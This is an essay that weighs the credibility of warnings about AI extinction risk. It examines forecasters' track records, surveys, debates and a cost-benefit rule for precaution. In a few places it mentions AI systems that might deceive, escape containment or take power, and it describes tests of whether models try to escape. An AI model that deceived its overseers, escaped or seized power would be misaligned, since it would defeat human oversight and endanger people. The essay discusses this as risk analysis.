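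People with similar jobs and similar information have given very different estimates of the risk. That is some evidence that they aren't just copying one another, but no reassurance that their estimates are accurate. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the three companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time limit, and that Marcus Williams's conditional 70% reportedly covers only three years. That works out to about a one-in-three chance each year, much higher than if the 70% were spread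 over a decade.

Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety staff are over-represented. This last bias extends beyond these interviews, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom work in AI safety. Suppose that 95% of safety researchers would call the risk serious if it were serious, and 90% would still do so if it weren't. One researcher calling it serious would then multiply the odds that it is serious by less than 1.06. Ten such opinions, even if they were otherwise independent, would multiply those odds by only 1.7, while a single safety researcher who called the risk negligible would halve them.

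The same discount applies to sceptics. People who fear AI are unlikely to spend a career selling chips for it, so ten chip executives who call it safe add very little, while one who called it deadly would be worth hearing. Someone who rejects the danger because LeCun does adds no independent evidence, and the several people who signed the Noema essay are making one argument together. However, Fisher and Severini describe the people who doubt that AI will transform society as a more eclectic group than those who expect it to. If sceptics reach the same conclusion for unrelated reasons, their agreement counts for more.

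The most informative speakers are often those whose background would lead you to expect the opposite view. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticises extinction warnings for making claims that nobody could disprove. Mary Phuong took part in Palisade's series about the danger even though she works at Google DeepMind, which would presumably prefer her to say its products are harmless. She also told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

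## How accurate have earlier warnings and forecasts been?

Goldman uses the example of a solar eclipse to show how a novice can check an expert's record. Only an astronomer can say today whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, will have an eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in that way, so people can score only predictions about earlier steps, such as how well AI systems will do on a test by a certain year, how much money they will earn, or how governments will react. A good score is evidence that someone understands how AI is developing, but weaker evidence that they know what a superintelligence would do.

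### Famous predictions

People remember striking successes and embarrassing failures, so famous predictions are a poor sample of anyone's judgement. The predictions below come from prominent people on both sides, and nearly all include a date or a definite limit on what AI would do.

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", with some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't come. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, later worked with Kokotajlo on "AI 2027", so he isn't a neutral judge. Many other people made forecasts in 2021, and this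 one is famous because it did well, which is the same selection problem Clarke and Eddy had with their Cassandras.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasting record is poor, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, reviews it. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky thought that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would wipe out humanity by default. Two years later he expected his small institute to build an AI more intelligent than people, probably around 2008 or 2010. He has since disowned much of what he wrote at that age, and few people would want to be judged by their opinions at 20. But his present forecast resembles the nanotechnology one, in that a technology arrives suddenly and kills everybody, so a listener can fairly ask what has changed in his reasoning besides the technology.

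Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and in 2025 he told The New York Times that he had meant only reading scans, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Although the forecast wasn't about extinction, the mistake is relevant to his current estimate of that risk, because he knew how good the software was becoming but misjudged how quickly it would replace people in a job.

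Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, made the opposite mistake. In 2020 she used the growth in computing power to estimate when AI would transform the world. According to Alexander's later assessment, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms nearly 4 times as efficient and the second 243 times. That error would make the forecast much too slow even if her other figures were excellent.

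Sceptics have a mixed record too. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too, because no text explains this. About a year later, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun could reply that a correct answer doesn't show an understanding of physics, but he would then need to name another test that a model could fail.

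Steven Pinker seldom gives dates, so the accuracy of his forecasts is hard to judge. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), he predicted that machines would threaten stock analysts before manual workers, and that gardeners, receptionists and cooks were "secure in their jobs for decades to come". More than thirty years later, that seems right about gardeners and cooks, and more accurate overall than most forecasts from that time. He has conceded that he underestimated language models.

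Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve predictions about 2025 and finds one right, one partly right and ten wrong or mostly wrong. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, who predicted that by the end of the year no single AI system would manage more than four of the tasks on a list he had agreed with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Nine of the ten wrong or mostly wrong predictions overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei that it would be writing 90% of code within six months. Brundage had expected AI capabilities dangerous enough to kill hundreds of people or do billions of dollars of damage. Taylor calls her list a convenience sample and says that people who make bold predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive.

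### Grading "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" is a better test than a famous remark because the group published many predictions and promised to check them. Its follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario for each measurable prediction, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. It puts overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's speed.

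Their method was fairly strict. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so they averaged the categories instead. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best they recorded was 74.5%. They had expected the leading company to be worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion. Most of their predictions that didn't involve numbers held up, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice. However, they had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the lead was two months at most.

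*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's assessment, is more favorable. It gives a score of 80% for the same model on the same test, notes that another model had scored 82% by late September, and calls the forecast "remarkably close". Companies often publish two scores for a model, a lower one for a single attempt and a higher one for the best of several, so both graders could be reporting accurately. But the forecast came out in April 2025, so its predictions for that summer looked only a few months ahead.

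Dividing the scenario's timeline by their 65% figure gives new dates. The scenario's dramatic year, 2027, began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, 21 months of progress takes 32 months, so the events of that year would start in December 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The authors also expected growth in computing power to slow, which would add as much as another year.

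They regraded the scenario in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed, and uses 75% to calculate new dates. They dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the improvement. They call the scenario's account of mid-2026 "more of a miss". By that point in the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Nobody has reported such a merger, and the graders doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic are secure even against AI agents. Their biggest numerical error was predicting far more public attention to AI than there has been. But one of the graders says in a comment at Second Thoughts that revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario since February.

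Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. So for Kokotajlo it was a real forecast, and it was somewhat too fast, although people sometimes defend it by saying that it was always meant to be a fast scenario. Lifland himself had expected a superhuman programmer in 2030, about a year later than their computer model predicted, and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

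The grade covers the scenario's predictions about the pace of AI, but its claims about danger have not yet been graded. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objects that, until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have earned some trust on Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build powerful AI systems, but hardly any on whether those systems would take power and keep it.

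Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, a similar forecast that predicted human-level AI by 2027, has received similar marks. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade away, as clearly wrong.

### "Nearly without exception, wrong"

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus endorses the newsletter writer Casey Mock's much harsher verdict on people who warn of doom, which is that their predictions have been "nearly without exception, wrong". Marcus thinks these people believed companies' hype and so helped make those companies rich.

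The passage Marcus quotes contains no list of failed predictions. Critics who do give examples often cite statements that weren't predictions. For example, the 2023 letter in favor of a six-month pause contained no date for a catastrophe, so humanity's survival so far doesn't refute it.

A survey from the start of 2025 allows a fairer test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and others, scored 421 people's forecasts for that year. Most of the forecasters were junior AI professionals, and three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do all human work would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If Mock is right, such a group should have done badly.

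| Question about the end of 2025 | Level when they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
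| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced a much stronger model around the time of the survey, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 72%. The median forecasts for those two tests were still good, but the forecasts for hacking, computer use and revenue were too low. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would move its rating from "medium" to "high" for the danger that its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did so.

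So the charge is false about worried people's predictions of AI's abilities, but closer to the truth about their predictions of society. Part of Mock's complaint is that they expect politicians to respond sensibly to careful arguments and can't foresee bad faith or impulsiveness. These forecasters expected three times as much public concern as there was. "AI 2027" also overestimated public attention, and Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was wrong about propaganda. This group has done worst at predicting how governments and the public behave, and several steps on the way to a catastrophe, as well as most ways of preventing one, depend on that behavior.

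The survey's good results are compatible with the poor results Taylor found, because she graded individuals' public posts, where startling claims get more attention, while Epoch AI used the median answer from hundreds of people.

People who worry about AI also disagree about when very capable systems will arrive. Anthropic has said it expects systems that match Nobel prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research exists to reduce the dangers of AI, but its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that about a 6% chance. If Anthropic's date passes without such a system, that will count against Anthropic and slightly in favour of Redwood. A critic who gives "the doomers" a single score will miss this difference.

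Marcus's own forecast is still open. In summer 2025 he listed the failings of language models, among them weak reasoning, hallucination and poor chess, and said that expecting all of them to be solved within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That period runs until 2027 or 2028, and he will be right if even one of the problems remains unsolved. But some of his supporting claims look weaker now. He saw no evidence that models could outcompete human scientists except in menial work, and a year later *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) described "dozens of esoteric theorems falling to AI". Its author had predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer he thought he had been wrong, although the case turned out to be less clear than he first assumed.

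### What larger studies found

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like non-experts', and predictions that had already failed were much like those whose dates had not yet passed. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says human-level AI is about twenty years away and offers only their expertise as support.

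*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a philosophy and religion student, cites two earlier disappointments in AI. In a 1973 British report, most AI researchers admitted they were disappointed with the previous 25 years. A Japanese project cost $850 million and had achieved little when it ended in 1992.

More recently, forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, collected forecasts of AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters predicted much lower scores than AI systems achieved. By the second year the AI experts had adjusted, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

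The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lets readers compare forecasters' short-range accuracy with their fear of AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| What happened | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
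|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The results surprised both the experts and the superforecasters, but they surprised the superforecasters more. In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky had given at least a 16% chance of an Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, and Paul Christiano had given 8%. The experts' probability for the Olympiad result was 3.7 times the superforecasters', so a novice who had trusted the two groups equally should now lean towards the experts on questions about AI progress. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but this greatly overstates the evidence in the experts' favour, because the same advances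 in AI produced all four results and they are closer to one surprise than to four.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the overall results give little reason to trust the experts' higher estimates of AI risk over the other group's. Both groups overestimated green technology, for example. One expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the other expected 0.6 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

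The institute then sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected AI to match human workers by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so the result doesn't rule out a link between fear of AI and accuracy about AI. But it does mean that neither sceptics nor the worried group can dismiss the other as bad forecasters. The next large batch of answers comes in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

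### The argument from failed apocalypses

Many people say that somebody is always predicting the end of the world and the world is still here, without looking at individual records. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as threats that were supposed to destroy civilisation, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

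The essay's history is evidence against the claim that people panic about every new technology. According to the essay, even steam engines caused no popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution, when only a few intellectuals thought much about where technology was going. In the later nineteenth century some of them worried that coal would run out, but the public took no notice. The first such fear to spread widely came after the First World War, when writers everywhere predicted that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation.

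That first popular warning of apocalypse is also a poor example of a false alarm. Civilisation survived, but the next war killed tens of millions of people, and Palladium credits some writers with foreseeing the bombing of cities. Warnings about nuclear weapons are poor examples too, because most described what would happen in a nuclear war, and there hasn't been one.

Palladium's essay grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. Still, the long list of failed predictions can reasonably lower a listener's starting estimate for a new one. Someone who knows only that it predicts doom should think it very unlikely, and should then look for something that sets it apart from the others.

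In the student essay on apocalyptic claims, the author compares AI researchers with evangelical Christians who expect the end times and with climate scientists, and concludes that climate scientists have earned belief because they made predictions that could have failed. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all predicted warming and ten got the amount about right. The author argues that AI researchers have neither comparable data nor a history of accuracy, and that their hope of a world transformed by machines resembles the Christian hope of a new kingdom.

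A warning's resemblance to religious belief is little evidence against it, since a true belief can resemble a religious one. Asking for a track record is fair, and people who forecast AI now have the beginnings of one. Their record is much shorter than the climate scientists' record, and it covers the arrival of powerful AI, not the extinction being warned about, whereas climate models predicted the warming itself.

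The list of failures is also flawed because, as the student essay points out, nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out. Suppose people on each of 2,000 planets invent ten dangerous technologies. On half the planets, each invention has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and on the other half the chance is 20%. About 990 of the safer planets and 107 of the more dangerous ones will survive all ten inventions. On every surviving planet, an essayist can truthfully write that people have predicted doom ten times and have always been wrong.

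A survivor might answer that survival is still a good sign, because nine out of ten survivors live on the safer planets. Philosophers disagree about whether people may use their own existence as evidence in this way. Even if people may, surviving earlier technologies is only weak evidence about a technology that is supposed to be dangerous because it can outthink people.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

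Defenders of early warnings often cite a review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2013 report from the European Environment Agency. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and agreed that only four were. One was the American swine flu scare of 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The others concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.

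Hansen and Tickner's four out of 88 (under 5%) is not an error rate for warnings, because they started from cases that critics had already complained about, not from a list of all warnings. They were also looking for needless regulation, so they didn't count a baseless warning as one of the four if no government had acted on it. Nor did they count warnings about dangers that scientists were still debating. The other 84 cases therefore include real hazards, warnings that nobody acted on and questions that nobody has settled.

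The review shows that critics are careless when they compile lists of false alarms, but it can't show that a new warning is probably true. It was also limited to health and the environment, where regulators can usually count the sick or measure the pollution.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 looks more like a real false alarm. But the company had warned about spam and fake news, not extinction, so its mistake is evidence about how well an AI company can foresee small harms, but little evidence about how well it can foresee large ones.

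### Disasters that people prevent

A warning can also look false because people took it seriously and removed the danger. The result is the same as when people prepare for an imaginary danger, because no disaster occurs in either case.

The usual example is the year 2000 problem. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Some people expected power cuts, bank failures and falling aircraft. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. People who had done the repairs thought they had prevented a disaster, but much of the public thought the danger had never been real.

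Countries such as Italy and Russia started fixing the year 2000 computer bug late and spent relatively little on it, yet they had few serious failures, which suggests that the worst predictions were exaggerated. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those countries could use software that others had already repaired, and some depended less on computers. The bug was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that had not been repaired miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

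The same argument will start over AI if governments restrict it and no catastrophe follows. If none has happened by September 2036, when the ten years in Evan Hubinger's warning end, his supporters will credit the restrictions and his critics will count his warning among the failed ones. With the year 2000 problem, engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke, and afterwards anyone could compare how Italy and the United States had fared. Researchers can run a similar test on AI by checking whether models in a closed environment try to escape or deceive. They can't compare countries, because a superintelligence that escaped from one would threaten all the others.

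## How do audiences in fact judge the warnings?

Most people come across warnings about AI in a headline or a short clip, and few will spend the hours it takes to check the speaker's past predictions. They rely instead on other cues, which psychologists have been measuring since the 1940s. One of these is the name attached to a claim.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave a Yale history class short articles on four controversies of the day. For each article, some students saw a source they trusted named as the author, and others saw one they didn't. One article was about whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Its named author was either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which only 1% had rated trustworthy.

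Sixty-one students each read four articles, for a total of 244 readings. They answered questions before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The opinion figures are net, meaning the students who moved towards an article's view minus those who moved away from it.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered correctly straight afterwards | 84% | 81.5% |
| Net change of opinion straight afterwards | 23.0% | 6.6% |
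| Net change of opinion four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

The students in Hovland and Weiss's study learned as much from sources they distrusted as from those they trusted, but at first they were less willing to believe what the distrusted sources said. After a month that difference was gone. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered some of the content but no longer connected it with its source. Later researchers doubted that distrusted sources become more persuasive over time, and the evidence is clearer that trusted sources lose their advantage. If the same happens with AI, someone impressed by a scientist's warning may be no more convinced a month later than if a stranger had given it. Hovland and Weiss didn't expect the source's influence to fade this way when people strongly associate a speaker with a position, as many do with Yudkowsky.

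The name also affected how students judged the argument. Among those who didn't already agree with an article, 50% thought its facts justified its conclusion when they trusted the source, but only 37% did when they distrusted it. So a listener who tries to judge only the reasoning may still be influenced by who the speaker is. Reading an argument before finding out who made it would help.

### Three executives and a break-in

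Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment that gives people the same extinction warning but varies whether it comes from a scientist, a company head or a former employee. The nearest thing is a set of focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions.

In late July 2026 Engagious, a research firm, told groups of liberals and conservatives that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced the three names with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

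Engagious gives no figures or sample size. It also changed other parts of the script, adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the break-in may not explain all of the improvement. Still, it would be reasonable for people to give more weight to an event that both companies have confirmed than to the word of three men who sell AI. But they may have given the break-in too much weight, because it is evidence for only one step towards extinction.

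Participants were also skeptical of reassurance. When Engagious tested an optimistic script, they didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and economic growth.

There is even less evidence on whether explaining a mechanism makes a warning more convincing. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace (2024) describes a casual survey in which she and a colleague showed Americans various arguments for AI risk. She found the results confusing. A cleaner test would be to explain the mechanism to some people and only name the risk to others. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) used roughly that design for the risks of asking chatbots about health, but nobody appears to have tried it with warnings about extinction.

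### An hour at Harvard

Some people who hear the argument at length change their minds, especially if it is new to them. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, a moderator put objections to him for 35, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the risk, assuming nobody restrains AI companies, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

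Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, which is a little worrying after an hour with one speaker. The study had no second audience listening to a sceptic, who might have moved them just as far the other way, and Soares also co-wrote the paper.

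Asking people directly whether they have changed their minds can give much bigger numbers. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. At Harvard, where the organisers compared anonymous answers, only a third of the answers went up. The audiences were different, but people may also say they are more concerned because they can tell what the questioner hopes to hear.

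### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell before an audience in Canada. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Before the debate 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards 64% agreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell because the side that gains votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

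The debate's result is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded. Von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Nobody has said how many people replied. If 44% of the motion's supporters and 50% of its opponents answered the email, support would fall from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind.

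A small net shift in a debate poll can also hide many individual changes of mind. Munk Debates said after the debate that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but three percentage points was the net shift. Twenty percent of the audience could have switched one way and 17 percent the other.

The motion is also vague. It gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could honestly have voted either way. A vote against the motion also doesn't show which argument for calm the voter accepted. In von Wendt's summary, LeCun thought that people would build superintelligence and keep it under control. Mitchell thought it wasn't coming in the foreseeable future, and that if it did come, it would be smart enough to understand what people really want.

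Von Wendt, who sides with Bengio and admits his bias, suspected that Mitchell's dismissive manner made LeCun seem moderate. One commenter thought instead that the audience had liked her confidence. Another thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points but moved towards Bengio's position, because the sceptics had told him nothing new.

### Do warnings crowd out present harms?

There is better evidence on the claim that extinction talk distracts people from the harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed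 people's ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | First experiment to ask | Repeat with 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, unclear |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

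"Unclear" means the change could easily be due to chance once the researchers allow for how many hypotheses they tested. They registered 69 in advance, and with that many, a few will look true by luck.

Only the −0.42 result fits the charge that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not appear in the larger repeat. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

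Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or job losses, at least for the few minutes the experiment lasted. But the critics' complaint is often about politicians and editors, who have limited time and space, and an experiment with headlines can't test whether extinction warnings lead them to neglect other harms.

Extinction is also a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last. The researchers take extinction seriously and want the public to demand AI rules, but the result suited the strategy they were recommending.

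One suggested explanation is that people avoid reminders of death. That may be part of it, but messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, did moderately well. In any case, the test measured what would move people to act, which may have little to do with what they believe. A person could think extinction quite likely and still sign the petition about schools.

### What the polls ask

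Trippenbach and colleagues report that in June 2025, about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland answered questions about AI. About 42% thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they do. It's hard to say how this distrust affects the way people judge a warning. People who think AI companies are reckless might believe an executive who says the product is dangerous, or they might assume he is advertising it.

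Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about making extinction risk a global priority. When a student association put the same sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. Far fewer people name AI without being prompted. In a survey reported in Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, 300 people named the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, and only 24% included AI, robots or computers. The respondents came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. A commenter on *Paper summary*, a post about the group's earlier research, warned that Prolific's members are unusually liberal and educated.

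No published poll since September 2026 seems to have asked whether people think the warnings are sincere. Even professionals who manage executives' reputations interpret the warnings differently. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling says the talk of doom is "part fundraising", while Paul Keary, who heads the consultancy Teneo, says some executives see genuine concern in it.

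### Why did Coxon's thread spread?

By 13 September 2026, five days after he resigned, Jacob Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. The blogger paddo (2026) gives these figures in *I Agree With Jacob*. Nobody has tested why Coxon's post drew so many more views, and three resignations are too few to separate the possible causes, so what follows is interpretation.

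All three were insiders, so insider status doesn't explain it. Leike had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence and was far more senior than Coxon.

The blogger himself attributes the thread's success to **colleagues' confirmation**. He writes that the companies' staff kept quiet after earlier resignations. This time Evan Hubinger agreed in public and added a number, two other Anthropic researchers called the account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist said the moment called for "extreme caution". This support seems likely to have helped a good deal, but colleagues may also have spoken up partly because the thread had already spread widely.

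Timing probably gave the thread a quick start. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. The blogger attributes this to an ordinary press embargo, though some sceptics saw a plot. In either case, a prepared launch isn't enough to produce 169 million views.

Recent incidents may have mattered more to journalists and politicians than to everyone else. The Hugging Face break-in was two months old, but most of the people Engagious spoke to in August hadn't heard of it. Prospect suggests the thread was perhaps a final straw after years of growing unease about AI.

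The three resignations also carried somewhat different warnings, although the blogger says they were the same. Leike's best-known line was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint about a company's priorities. Coxon said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A claim that frightening would probably have reached more people even without the other advantages.

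### Popular cues and useful ones

Some of what persuades people is good evidence, but for a narrower claim than the one they end up believing. One of Coxon's claims was about what AI's builders believe, and the colleagues at Anthropic who confirmed it were about the best possible witnesses on that question. They were much weaker witnesses on whether AI will kill everyone. Similarly, Oppenheimer's expertise in physics was a good reason to trust him about atomic submarines, but not about cinemas.

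Other cues carry almost no information about how likely a catastrophe is. A thread's 169 million views show that it was interesting, and a calm or scornful manner on stage mostly shows what kind of debater the speaker is.

Audiences may also overlook useful evidence. Participants in these experiments were never told how a speaker's earlier forecasts had turned out, or asked whether the warning gave dates and specified what would count against it. So nobody knows whether audiences ignore such information or have just never been given it.

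## What should be done about a credible but unproven warning?

People insure their houses against fire because the premium is small and a fire would ruin them, even though most don't expect one. In the same way, a minister could think that Evan Hubinger is probably wrong about extinction and still fund tests of AI systems. Another minister could think he is right but vote against a ban on advanced AI, expecting other countries to ignore it.

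### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose a harm has probability p if nobody takes a certain measure, and would cost L if it happened. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such cases, is p × L. A measure that removes a share r of the probability lowers the expected loss by p × r × L, so it is worth its cost C when

p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest probability at which the measure pays:

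p > C ÷ (r × L)

In an example with invented numbers, a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A testing programme costs $2 billion and removes 1% of the catastrophe's probability. A long ban on improving AI costs $5 trillion, mostly in benefits that people go without, and removes half of the probability.

| Probability of catastrophe | Testing saves, on average | The ban saves, on average |
|---|---|---|
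| 0.1% | $1 billion, not worth it | $50 billion, not worth it |
| 2% | $20 billion, worth it | $1 trillion, not worth it |
| 20% | $200 billion, worth it | $10 trillion, worth it |

Testing is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%, and the ban only if it is above 10%. Two people who put the risk at 0.5% and 8% should therefore both support testing and oppose the ban, although their estimates differ by a factor of 16.

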